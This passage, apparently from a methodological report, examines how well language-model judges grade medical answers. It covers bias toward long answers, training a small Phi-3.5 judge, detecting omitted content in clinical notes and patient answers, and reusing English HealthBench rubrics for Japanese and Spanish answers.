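Wrong rejections do more damage if they affect some models more than others. Each answering model wrote 100 answers, and the next table shows how many the physician and each judge accepted. These counts are also derived from the published percentages.

| Answering model | Average length (characters) | Physician | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-Next-80B | MedGemma-27B |
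|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 13B | 121 | 29 | 9 | 7 | 20 | 26 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen 4B | 296 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,620 | 37 | 22 | 33 | 38 | 65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,853 | 35 | 10 | 26 | 29 | 48 |
| MedGemma 4B | 1,909 | 34 | 12 | 24 | 30 | 48 |

The physician's grades put Gemma only six points ahead of the fine-tuned Llama model, while Gemini's put it 19 points ahead and MedGemma-27B's put it 22 points ahead. A hospital using either judge to choose between the two models would overestimate Gemma's lead. Qwen3-Next-80B's scores were within nine points of the physician's for every model, but partly because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancelled out.

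Belmadani and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 and Gemini tend to reject concise answers. Their detailed results support this only for Gemini, which accepted 14 of the 44 correct answers from the two terse models (32%) and 52 of the 106 from the three wordy ones (49%). GPT-5.1 accepted 32% of the correct answers in both groups.

Most of the judges also accepted more wrong answers when the answers were long. Gemini accepted 3% of the wrong answers from the terse models and 16% of those from the wordy ones. MedGemma-27B accepted 15% and 39%. These judges were therefore more lenient with long answers, whether right or wrong. A long answer is more likely to mention the expected information somewhere, and the Polish results suggest that judges then overlook errors in the rest.

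But the models differed in more than length. Both terse models were fine-tuned and the other three were standard releases, so the judges may have reacted to style or content. A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. An evaluator could isolate the effect of length by adding true but unnecessary sentences to some short answers, or cutting unnecessary parts from long ones, and having the judge grade both versions.

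### Training a small judge on 184 examples

Belmadani and colleagues also trained Phi-3.5-mini to be less lenient. They started with 100 answers to other French medical questions, which a clinician had labelled. They added 42 negative examples by swapping answers between questions, and 42 positive ones by having GPT-4o paraphrase the reference. The model first learned to reproduce the labels. In a second stage, it produced several verdicts per example and received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, a penalty of 1 for each wrong one, and a small bonus for using the right output format.

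| Version of Phi-3.5-mini | Correctly accepted (of 150) | Wrongly accepted (of 350) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 147 | 262 | 47.0% | 0.526 |
| After the first stage | 137 | 216 | 54.2% | 0.545 |
| After both stages | 95 | 88 | 71.4% | 0.571 |

The gain in accuracy is large and statistically significant, but the gain in F1 is not. Training removed 174 wrong acceptances but also 52 correct ones. Because most answers in the test were wrong, stricter grading was bound to raise accuracy, and the trained model's 71.4% is only slightly better than rejecting every answer would achieve. But kappa also rose from 0.15 to 0.36, so the model became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With 3.8 billion parameters, it performs roughly as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini on this test, which is useful for a hospital that can't send data to an outside company.

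Both stages seem to have been necessary. Accuracy was 54% with the second stage alone and 49% with a very short first stage. The team compared these versions on the same 500 answers it used for the final results, which may slightly overstate the accuracy of the best version.

Belmadani and colleagues conclude that training also made the judge less sensitive to which model wrote the answer. Their figures don't clearly support this. The range of F1 scores across the five answering models widened, from 0.43–0.56 before training to 0.44–0.62 afterwards. The trained judge accepted 5% of the wrong answers from the terse models and 41% of those from the wordy ones. It also accepted 11 of the fine-tuned Llama model's answers and 46 of Gemma's, a difference of 35, while the physician accepted numbers that differed by six.

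The training data may explain this. A single medically adapted Qwen model wrote all the original answers, so the judge saw little variety in style. Anyone repeating the experiment should include answers from several models, especially long answers that contain the expected information but also a serious error.

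## Finding what an answer leaves out

An omission is harder for a judge model to catch than a false statement because the answer contains no text to check. Answer C, "Adrenaline 0.5 mg by the intramuscular route", is accurate and seems complete, so only a grader who expects a second dose will notice that the answer doesn't mention one. Reiter explains in *Dont ignore omissions!* that an evaluator looking for omissions first needs a list of what the text should contain, and that writing this list requires knowledge of the subject.

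Omissions also get less attention from researchers than hallucinations do. When Reiter searched the papers of ACL 2025, a large conference on language technology, 96 mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission". Oukelmoun and colleagues (2025), whom Reiter quotes, point out that medical datasets also focus more on hallucinations than on omissions. Yet omissions may be the greater danger. Reiter describes a study by Wu and colleagues (2025) that tested language models on 100 real medical cases. The models gave responses that could cause serious harm in 23% of cases, and 76% of those responses were omissions.

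### Planted omissions in clinical notes

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on English clinical notes of the kind AI scribes write from a recorded consultation. The judge reads the transcript and the note and looks for problems.

The test required notes with a known omission. The team could not use clinicians' notes as the complete versions, because all 98 that it checked differed materially from their transcripts. Instead, language models listed the facts in each transcript, and the team used the lists to repair the notes, then deleted one fact from each. Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the attempts failed a later check. The final test has 293 notes with one omission, 202 with one added or altered statement, and 112 complete notes.

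Fox and colleagues used two measures of how well a judge detects omissions. For the paired score, the judge grades a flawed note and its complete version separately. The score is the share of pairs in which the flawed note gets the lower grade, with ties counting half, so guessing would give 0.50. Because the complete version isn't available in practice, they also measured how often a judge flags notes with an omission and how often it flags complete notes.

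| Method | Paired score, omissions | Paired score, added or altered content | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, score from 0 to 10 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary judge, yes or no | 0.59 | 0.87 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Listing the facts, then checking each separately | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listing and checking within one prompt | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

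The ordinary judges in the table are the best of eight versions, and their instructions included checking whether anything important was missing. They still detected added or altered content far better than omissions. The yes-or-no judge found many omissions, but only because it flagged so many notes, including a third of the complete ones.

Listing the facts before checking the note helped. The method in the third row extracts the facts from the transcript, grades how serious it would be to omit each one, and flags a note if any critical fact is missing. It found 40% of the critical omissions. The method in the last row lists and checks the facts in a single request, using a prompt that an optimisation program wrote, and found 59%. Both methods missed most omissions overall.

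Most of the improvement comes from checking each fact separately rather than from the list itself. On a subset of the notes, giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired score from 0.57 to 0.63. Checking each fact separately raised it to 0.79.

How the separate verdicts are combined also matters. The method checks about 38 facts per note, so one missing fact barely lowers the average. On the same subset, a pass mark for average coverage caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same verdicts. Both flagged 2.1% of the complete notes.

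Ordinary judges may do better than they did in the first two rows, because the team had them answer without reasoning first. With reasoning, an ordinary judge's paired score on the subset rose from 0.57 to 0.67, as high as the single prompt's. A judge from Google's Gemini family, with the ordinary instructions, found about 20% of the omissions while flagging less than 4% of the complete notes. But in both cases the judge was still much better at noticing added or altered content than omissions.

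Checking facts separately had a paired score of only 0.66 on added or altered content, because an invented statement doesn't reduce coverage.

### How far this applies to answers

A note should record what came up in the consultation, so the transcript contains everything the judge has to look for. A medical question comes with no such source. The nearest equivalent is a reference answer in which clinicians have already marked the necessary claims. The anaphylaxis reference has four necessary claims, compared with the 38 facts in Fox and colleagues' work, so checking each one should be easier, and their detection rates are probably too low for short references.

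One group of failures doesn't apply to answers to medical questions. In 57 of the notes, the fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note, and the rule about critical facts flagged none of them. This is a fault in a clinical note, because a doctor may look only under one heading, but an answer can mention the second dose anywhere. When those 57 notes are excluded, the rule found 31% of the omissions and the single prompt found 44%.

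A judge that has the reference may also be too strict about missing detail. In the Polish study by Lasik and colleagues, all seven judges rejected some brief answers that the expert accepted. Marking the necessary claims would show a judge which missing details matter.

### Judging completeness without a reference

Without a reference answer, the judge must infer what the patient needed to know. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues tested this in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), using two sets of English answers for patients. MedExpert has 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Clinicians listed the omissions in these answers and rated the harm each could do. By that standard, 34% of the answers were incomplete. The other set has 1,281 answers from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by clinicians. Its labels are less direct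 because GPT-4.1 decided which criteria each answer met.

Three judges (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5 Mini and OpenBioLLM-70B, which has extra biomedical training) graded the answers on a three-point scale, a five-point scale and a checklist. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, which is 0.50 for guessing. AUC was 0.49 to 0.56 on MedExpert and at most 0.66 on HealthBench. Clinicians would still have had to read 90% to 92% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

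Adding worked examples to the prompt mainly made the judges flag more answers. With the three-point scale on HealthBench, GPT-5 Mini's F1 for finding incomplete answers rose from 0.54 to 0.67, but its AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

Checklists written by a model didn't help either, with AUCs of 0.50 or 0.51 on MedExpert. This fits the results for clinical notes, where the list came from the transcript. A model that misses a warning when it grades an answer may well miss it when it writes a checklist. DeLucia and colleagues excluded the HealthBench result, in which judges using the clinicians' criteria reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93, because the labels came from GPT-4.1 applying those same criteria. The high AUCs show only that different models apply a given list in much the same way.

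Even when the judge and the clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason in only 24.6% of cases. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to stop exercising and which conditions rule it out.

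Both additions seem sensible, so a judge that gives a different reason from the clinician's isn't necessarily wrong. Also, GPT-5 Mini, not a clinician, compared the reasons. Still, a developer who revised the answer based only on the judge's feedback would leave out the warning the clinician wanted. An evaluator testing a judge should therefore compare both its verdicts and the omissions it identifies with a clinician's.

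When only the judge called an answer incomplete, the missing detail was optional in 50% to 81% of cases, depending on the scale. The judge had missed the omission in 49% to 77% of the cases where only the clinician called the answer incomplete. Some prompts encourage judges to penalize the lack of optional details. One in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) includes the instruction to "find the smallest omission that could cause even very low level of harm", and almost any short answer has such an omission.

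### Why 89% accuracy can mean little

*LLMs as Medical Safety Judges* (Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues, 2025) reports results that look much better. Five open models judged 1,080 English answers to patients' questions, also without a reference. They rated each answer as missing no content, missing content of little clinical significance or missing content of great clinical significance. Three annotators with clinical or public health training also rated every answer, and the models were scored against their median rating.

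| Judge | Accuracy on missing content |
|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 89% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79% |
| Prometheus 2 | 79% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13% |
| Always answering "none" | 86% |

The last row follows from the labels, since the annotators found nothing missing in 85.9% of the answers. Four of the five judges did worse than a program that always gives this verdict. Mixtral probably reported missing content in nearly every answer.

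OpenBioLLM beat the program by about three points, or roughly 33 answers, so it must have correctly labelled at least 33 of the 152 or so answers with missing content, about a fifth. It may have found more and offset the gain by wrongly flagging complete answers, but accuracy alone can't show this. The rarity of omissions explains most of the 89%, but not quite all of it.

DeLucia and colleagues had OpenBioLLM grade answers that were more often incomplete, using the same kind of three-point scale. The model found only 1% of the incomplete answers in either set, and its AUC was 0.50. This is strong evidence that high accuracy on mostly complete answers is a poor measure of how well a model finds omissions.

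The human labels in the earlier study were also inconsistent. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement and, like kappa, is 0 at chance level, was 0.13 for missing content. Such measures tend to be low when one label dominates, but an evaluator would still want more consistent labels before deciding whether to trust a judge.

Harmful omissions were common in *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), so rarity can't explain the poor agreement between its two graders. Gemini 3 Flash used a standard grading prompt to score 540 English answers from 0 to 4 for harm from omissions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers using a detailed protocol written by a physician. Opus found some harm in 372 answers, and Gemini gave 303 of these (81.5%) a zero. Kappa was 0.066. An earlier version of the paper, with 785 answers, reported 0.045.

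These figures compare two models and don't measure agreement with physicians. Physicians did check the protocol's scores on 100 answers, and agreement was moderate (weighted kappa of 0.57). The two models also had different instructions. When both used the same rubric on another 351 answers, kappa was 0.20, so the instructions probably account for part of the disagreement.

Gringras suggests that the standard judge checks whether an answer engages with the topic, while the protocol checks whether it leaves the patient with a workable plan. Advice to see a specialist may pass the first check, but it fails the second if the patient has already said that no specialist is available. An evaluator can at least tell the judge which check to apply.

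### A judge with a fixed list in Bengali

All of these results on omissions come from English text. Roy (2026), in *Beyond Omission*, also tested a judge in Bengali, though not on medical questions. Three models carried out 157 tasks, such as technical troubleshooting, in English, Bengali and a mixture of the two. Before any model answered, Roy listed the content each answer had to include. An item counted as critical if its absence alone could create a serious risk or defeat the task. The judge, GPT-5.4, then checked each item separately and recorded whether failed items were absent, wrong or insufficient.

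A native speaker rechecked whether the answer had omitted each of 81 critical items and agreed with the judge on 79. This is far better than the results for English medical answers. The judge probably did better because it had a list of items, fewer than five per task on average, and didn't have to generate them itself. But only one person did the recheck, and the tasks were probably easier to grade than medical advice. In a broader check of 60 answers, the judge and a native speaker agreed less on item scores in Bengali than in English, and the Bengali agreement fell slightly short of Roy's threshold.

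With its first instructions, the judge got five safety checks wrong on 30 test answers, partly because it treated a missing safeguard as an unsafe instruction. A judge grading medical answers could likewise record a missing warning as dangerous advice, so its prompt should define the two separately.

Roy counts content as omitted only if it is entirely absent, and this narrow definition affects the results. The models omitted almost no critical content in either language, but the two smaller ones conveyed less of it adequately in Bengali. In a medical answer, "Give adrenaline quickly" would count as insufficient rather than omitted, because it mentions the treatment. An evaluator who counted only omissions would miss such answers and could wrongly conclude that a model is equally complete in both languages.

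### Listing and weighting the necessary content

The evidence favours using the coverage check from claim checking with a list of necessary content written by clinicians, and judging each item separately as present, insufficient or absent. But the list needs to include some content that ordinary reference answers often leave out.

Warnings are the main example of what a short reference answer can leave out, because the expert who writes it may assume the reader knows when a symptom is an emergency. For each question, clinicians should therefore decide separately whether a complete answer needs red flags (signs of a dangerous condition), contraindications, or advice on when to seek care. For the anaphylaxis question, they would record that there are no contraindications to mention. The evaluator can then report missing warnings separately from other omissions.

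Each item also needs a weight based on the harm its absence could do. The clinicians who labelled MedExpert used four levels: mild, moderate, severe and life-threatening. They might rate a missing drug name in the anaphylaxis answer as life-threatening and a missing second dose as severe, since most patients recover after the first.

Grades of importance need written definitions. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of facts without definitions, agreement between the models was low (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric and a different pair of models, kappa was 0.66. People can also be unsure how to grade a fact. A physician on the team blindly regraded ten facts that the system had graded as critical. The physician agreed on only one at first and on six after seeing more context, though all ten seemed clinically important.

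*MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues) weights each fact missing from a patient's history by its importance to a simulated diagnosis, and found broad agreement with clinicians. This suits a history because doctors use it to work out what is wrong. For treatment advice, a better criterion is whether including the missing item would change what the patient or doctor does.

Clinicians may not have time to write a list for every text. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that learned which facts matter from hospital summaries that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use. It predicted the important sentences in a record better than a prompted judge did. A hospital could try this with records in its own language, but the method needs a source text, so it works for summaries, not for answers to open questions.

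Averaging the weighted items isn't enough, because several minor items can make up for a missing warning. The results for clinical notes support a rule that fails any answer with a severe or life-threatening omission. *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses a simple scale that works partly in this way. GPT-4o compared models' answers with replies physicians had written to patients on an English-language forum.

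| Score | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | The explanation, next steps and urgency match the physician's, the answer includes any warnings the physician gave, and nothing in it is false |
| 0.5 | The answer is relevant and contains nothing false, but has exactly one fault: a missing warning, a missing key recommendation, too much reassurance, or content too general to act on |
| 0 | The answer doesn't address the question or the right problem, contains a harmful error, or is dangerously wrong about the urgency |

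An answer can't get full marks if it leaves out a warning that the physician gave. But an answer that lacks both a warning and a key recommendation fits none of the three levels. The middle score also covers very different faults, so although GPT-5 got it for 47.5% of its answers, we can't tell from it how many of those lacked a warning. The physicians' replies averaged only 62 words, so they may have left out warnings themselves. Munnangi and Savage have not yet compared the judge's scores with physicians' ratings.

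On the five-point completeness scale in *HealMed*, an answer gets full marks if it contains all the essential information, even if it lacks other details from the reference. The scale distinguishes minor omissions from major ones, but again a single score can't show whether the missing item was a warning. An evaluator can use either scale for an overall grade and report the verdicts on individual items alongside it.

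### Planting omissions to test the grader

An evaluator can test a grader by taking answers that physicians have accepted as complete and deleting one necessary item from each. Answer C was made this way. The grader should pass the original answer, flag the shortened one, and name the deleted item.

A test of whether a grader notices a missing detail has to remove every mention of that detail. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) does this in its set of planted defects for clinical notes, deleting every copy of a detail such as a dose. It also has a control version in which 15% of the words are missing at random. A grader that reacts to this control as strongly as to a missing dose may be responding to damaged text rather than to the omission.

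In French, a careless deletion can leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to or an adjective with the wrong ending, either of which could reveal the omission. A native speaker should read every shortened answer, and a clinician should confirm that the item is gone and that the answer is incomplete without it.

The same test can measure whether language affects how well the grader notices omissions. If clinicians have approved an answer in both English and French, the evaluator can delete the same item from both versions and compare how often the grader notices. The test also needs enough missing warnings to measure their detection rate separately. If a grader found 40 of 50 missing warnings, its true detection rate could be from about 67% to 89%.

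Planted omissions are useful for comparing graders, but they don't predict how often a grader will be right on real answers. Fox and colleagues applied the rule about critical facts to 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. It flagged 52% of the notes with a confirmed omission, about twice the rate for planted ones. It also flagged 22% of the notes in which reviewers had confirmed no error, up from 2.7%. Real notes omit many small things at once, and real answers probably do too. The evaluator should therefore use real answers labelled by physicians to decide how serious an omission must be before an answer fails.

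## Applying an English rubric to answers in another language

A rubric lists the content an answer needs, with a weight for each item, and the errors that lose points. Physicians take a long time to write one, so evaluators working in other languages often reuse an English rubric. A medically sound answer can then lose points because the judge has to compare it with criteria in another language, or because a criterion assumes a foreign health system.

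### How HealthBench scores an answer

The best-known medical rubrics come from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations that Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model being tested writes the reply. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. A criterion carries positive points if it describes something a good answer contains, and negative points if it describes an error or a danger. Each criterion also belongs to one of five dimensions: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following.

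A judge model reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. If the criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy them all, but items after "such as" or "including" are only examples. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the answer makes the mistake. The score for one conversation is:

score = points of all criteria met / total of the positive points available

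A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, and a negative average counts as 0.

An invented rubric for the anaphylaxis question could have three criteria:

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends 0.5 mg of adrenaline into a muscle | +10 | Met | Not met | Met | Met |
| Says to repeat the dose after 5 minutes if there is no improvement | +5 | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
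| Says that older patients must not receive adrenaline | −8 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 15/15 = 1.00 | 5/15 = 0.33 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 7/15 = 0.47 |

This order is better than the one from the claim-based F1 score, which put D above C. But D loses points only because the rubric's author anticipated its false rule, and without the third criterion it would score 1.00. B recommends an intravenous dose and loses only the ten points for the correct route, so it scores the same as if it had not mentioned a route. A rubric penalises only the errors its authors foresaw, and physicians in one country may not foresee the errors that are likely in another.

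### Japanese answers under English criteria

All HealthBench criteria are in English, though about a fifth of the conversations are in other languages. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025) tested the criteria on answers written entirely in Japanese. GPT-4.1 translated all 5,000 conversations, answered them in Japanese, and graded its own answers against the English criteria. The paper compared the results with GPT-4.1's published scores on the original conversations.

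| Dimension | Original conversations | Japanese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.631 | 0.395 | −0.236 |
| Communication quality | 0.762 | 0.637 | −0.125 |
| Accuracy | 0.604 | 0.536 | −0.068 |
| Completeness | 0.393 | 0.329 | −0.064 |
| Context awareness | 0.381 | 0.343 | −0.038 |
| Overall | 0.479 | 0.446 | −0.033 |

The study's text gives 0.586 for communication quality in Japanese, which would make that drop larger. Accuracy held up much better than instruction following and communication. Hisada and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 kept its medical knowledge in Japanese but didn't phrase or structure its answers as the English criteria require.

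That reading is reasonable, but the figures aren't enough to confirm it. The score for every dimension fell by more than the overall score, which is odd because the overall score combines them, so the two studies may have calculated the dimension scores differently. The Japanese results also come from a single run. Some criteria depend on the language of the original conversation. For example, one penalises wording that is unnatural in Portuguese, which makes no sense for a Japanese answer.

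The study's main example is a conversation about what to eat after a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. The Japanese answer recommended a moderate amount of protein at each meal, from lean meat, fish, tofu or natto (fermented soybeans). The criterion required advice to eat more protein to feel full, with examples including tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The judge failed the answer, partly because it didn't mention these foods. Hisada and colleagues consider the answer appropriate for Japan and blame the judge's literal reading.

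The judge seems to have broken HealthBench's rule that such lists are only examples. But it also faulted the answer for not recommending more protein to feel full, which is a real difference in advice, so it could still have failed the answer if it had ignored the list of foods. A Japanese clinician would have to decide whether eating more protein is right for this patient, and no clinician checked the grading.

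The same study includes an example of worse clinical advice, from LLM-jp-3.1, an open Japanese model whose overall score was −0.062 (the team did not raise it to 0). A user with sickle cell anaemia who couldn't see a doctor asked about painkillers. The model suggested acetaminophen and ibuprofen but gave no doses and didn't list danger signs such as chest pain or fever. Those omissions would leave the answer incomplete in any language or country.

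Hisada and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether the material suited Japan. It rated 82% of the conversations usable as they were, but only 39% of the rubrics. The 39% figure probably overstates the problem, because the model gave one verdict on each conversation's whole set of criteria, and a single American telephone number could fail a set. Some mismatches are dangerous, however. One criterion accepts short-term use of clobetasol, a very strong steroid that is available only on prescription in Japan, without a doctor's supervision.

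### How physicians localised the rubrics

Some of the same researchers then had physicians adapt part of HealthBench to Japan. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) describe 79 conversations between an AI and a patient or other layperson, with 1,022 grading criteria. They also kept a GPT-5.5 translation without the physicians' adaptations, so they could measure what localisation changed.

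GPT-5.5 searched the web for Japanese guidelines and other official sources, then drafted a localised version of each conversation and criterion with citations. A specialist physician compared the draft with the English original and the plain translation. For each criterion, the specialist could accept the draft, keep the translation, write a new version or delete the criterion. Two other physicians then reviewed the result without knowing which text came from the model. The authors, some of them physicians, settled the remaining disputes.

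The specialists accepted the model's proposal for 80.7% of the criteria, kept the plain translation for 14.5% and rewrote 4.4%. Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria they checked. This rate is high partly because the reviewers saw text that a colleague had already corrected. The reviewers asked for changes to 14.1% of the criteria for which the specialists had kept the plain translation, compared with 5.0% of the model proposals they had accepted.

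The model was good at replacing names and numbers. It was not allowed to change point values or delete criteria, so the physicians made those decisions. Five criteria still contained foreign assumptions when they reached the reviewers, and all five looked Japanese. In one, the draft had inserted a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question. A reviewer who only looks for leftover foreign names would miss this kind of error.

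The whole process took about 80 hours of physicians' time and cost about 860,000 yen in fees, or 11,000 yen per conversation.

### What changed, and why

Of the 1,022 final criteria, 240 have the same text as the plain translation, 10 are new, and the other 772 differ from the translation. Two language models each ran twice to classify the reasons for these differences, and a reason counted only if all four runs agreed.

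| Reason for the change | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Adaptation to Japanese practice | 335 |
| Wording only | 231 |
| General improvement, including repair of faulty source criteria | 58 |
| No agreement on the reason | 148 |

Adapting an English rubric to Japan includes changing its emergency numbers, blood-pressure guidelines, insurance rules and references to drugs on sale. Changing a name is often not enough. In a conversation about cough syrup, the criterion itself had to change along with the brand, because the Japanese product has a different formula and the old criterion would have penalised a correct statement about its ingredients.

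Other changes repaired faults in HealthBench that have nothing to do with Japan. One criterion took away 8 points for sound advice on what to do while waiting for an ambulance. Another stopped mid-sentence after "Uses heavily technical terms like." In a conversation about postnatal depression, an answer could gain 7 points for suggesting that the user split or skip doses of an antidepressant, and lose 10 for recommending such a change without consulting the psychiatrist. About a third of the 67 criteria that reviewers flagged had problems that came from the English original. A translated rubric keeps these faults, so evaluators should check the source before translating it.

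### Grading identical answers with both rubrics

In 44 of the 79 conversations, localisation had changed only the criteria. Hisada and colleagues could therefore grade the same answers, three from each of 18 models, with both the translated and the localised rubric. Both rubrics were in Japanese, so this comparison does not measure any effect of mixing languages.

| Criteria | Verdicts that changed |
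|---|---|
| Identical in both rubrics | 7.3% |
| All criteria with changed text | 17.7% |
| Translation rephrased by the model | 10.7% |
| Adapted to Japan | 25.5% |
| Changed during the later reviews | 28.3% |

The first row measures noise, since the judge sometimes gives different verdicts on identical text. The rate of changed verdicts was about ten points higher for criteria whose text had changed. Rephrasing alone accounts for little of that difference, and adaptation to Japan accounts for much more.

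One user described sudden chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number, and not to drive. It also gave the number of a medical advice line. This answer scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the localised one. The original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, so the translated rubric had a 9-point criterion that required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of the 54 answers met it. The localised rubric required the Japanese number instead, and 48 answers met that criterion.

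Such errors are hard to see in average scores. Across the 44 conversations, localising the criteria raised scores by an average of only 0.018 (95% confidence interval −0.009 to 0.044). Some answers gained points and others lost them, so the changes partly cancelled out. Over all 79 conversations, the average gain was 0.027, and the models ranked in roughly the same order (Kendall rank correlation 0.817).

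A translated rubric might therefore be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which model is best, but it understated the lead of the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.11 higher than Qwen3-32B, an open model, with the translated rubric and 0.20 higher with the localised one. The commercial models gained most on the criteria specific to Japan, where knowledge of the local system had earned no credit under a foreign rubric.

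The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed fairly well with physicians on the localised criteria. The team had no physicians' verdicts for the translated criteria that it later changed, so some of the differences could arise because the judge applied one version less accurately. Judge error can't explain the chest-pain case, where the telephone numbers are clearly wrong.

### Spanish answers and the language of the rubric

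The Japanese comparison doesn't show whether an English rubric is unfair to answers in another language when the medical requirements are the same. The only direct medical evidence on this is a short remark about Spanish. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench to evaluate models they had trained, and they explain in an appendix to *Judging the Judges* why they kept only the English conversations. In exploratory checks, English answers to Spanish prompts often scored higher than Spanish answers. When the team translated the rubrics into Spanish, the average grade of the Spanish answers rose.

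If this holds up, the scoring is badly wrong for patients, since someone who asks in Spanish may be unable to read an English reply. Liu and colleagues suggest that comparisons between languages may partly measure whether the rubric and the answer share a language. However, they don't report the scores, the number of answers, the names of the models, or whether the Spanish rubric also raised the grades of English answers. If it did, the translation may have just made the judge more lenient. The English answers could also have been medically better, and no physician compared them.

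Several studies outside medicine have measured the effect of the rubric's language, but their results differ in direction. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four open models score texts in 27 languages from 1 to 5, first with English instructions and rubrics, then with both translated into the language of the text. Most of the texts were human-written references, which should score well.

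| Judge | Average change after translation | Change for Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.83 | +1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.10 | −0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.20 | −0.91 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.32 | +0.22 |

Translating the instructions helped Gemma, which had given these good texts unusually low scores under English instructions. On machine translations into African languages, Gemma's scores also agreed better with human ratings when the instructions were in the target language, while Aya's agreed worse. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated instructions, so poor translations may explain part of the harm. Still, Liu and colleagues might have seen a fall in Spanish instead of a rise if they had used a different judge.

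A higher score may also be less accurate. Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, trained small judge models to score Spanish and Basque answers. The judges' scores were closer to the reference scores when the rubric stayed in English, which is a reason not to translate a rubric by default. This doesn't show that the judges agree with people, because the reference scores came from GPT-4o, which had written each answer to deserve a particular mark.

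AI judges do not always favour English. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, asked four commercial models which of two answers was better, first in English and then in Chinese or a mixture of the two. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of the choices changed. When the models compared an English answer with its Chinese translation, they usually called a tie. When they did choose one, it was more often the Chinese version.

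Writing the rubric in the answer's language doesn't produce a common scale either. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave judges an existing set of English questions and answers and its professional translations into 22 other languages, each with a rubric in the matching language. Average scores differed across languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Languages with less digital text tended to score higher, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Spanish and French near the bottom. A model could therefore seem to give better advice in Hindi than in Spanish even when the content is the same.

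### Telling the three causes apart

An answer in another language can score low because its medical content is worse, because the judge handles the mixture of languages badly, or because the criterion is wrong for the country. To find out which, an evaluator can grade the same answer with the original English rubric, a faithful translation of it, and a version localised for the country.

| English rubric | Translated rubric | Localised rubric | Likely explanation |
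|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The mixture of languages |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | A criterion that is wrong for the country |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Worse medicine |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | Advice that is right abroad but wrong locally |

The anaphylaxis rubric gives an example of the second row. A French answer has the right drug, dose and route, but says to repeat the injection after ten minutes. It fails the five-minute criterion both in English and after translation. French guidance allows 5 to 10 minutes, so if the criterion allows the same range, the answer passes and its score rises from 0.67 to 1.00. A foreign rubric can also give points for harmful advice, as in the last row. An answer that recommends clobetasol without a prescription might pass the English criterion in Japan.

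A single changed verdict proves little, because 7.3% of verdicts change when identical text is graded again. The evaluator should grade each version several times and look at many criteria together. Faults in the English rubric should be fixed before translation, or the effect of the fixes will look like an effect of localisation. A bilingual clinician should confirm that the translated criteria require the same things as the English ones.

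Another control for the effect of language, which the Spanish check lacked, is to translate the answers into English, have a clinician check the translations, and grade them with both the English and the translated rubric. If the translated rubric also raises the scores of the English versions, the judge has become more lenient in general. If it raises only the scores of the original answers, the language mismatch is the more likely cause.

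Physicians then need to grade a sample of the answers whose verdicts changed. The test shows that the rubric affected the verdict, but the more lenient verdict may be wrong. Physicians also need to grade answers that fail under every version of the rubric, since a judge can be too strict in any language.

### Comparing scores between countries

Localisation makes scores harder to compare across languages. If graders use Japanese criteria for Japanese answers and American criteria for American ones, a difference in scores could come from the criteria. Hisada and colleagues warn against comparing scores on *JHealthBench-L* with scores on the English HealthBench, partly because the Japanese version also repairs faulty criteria.

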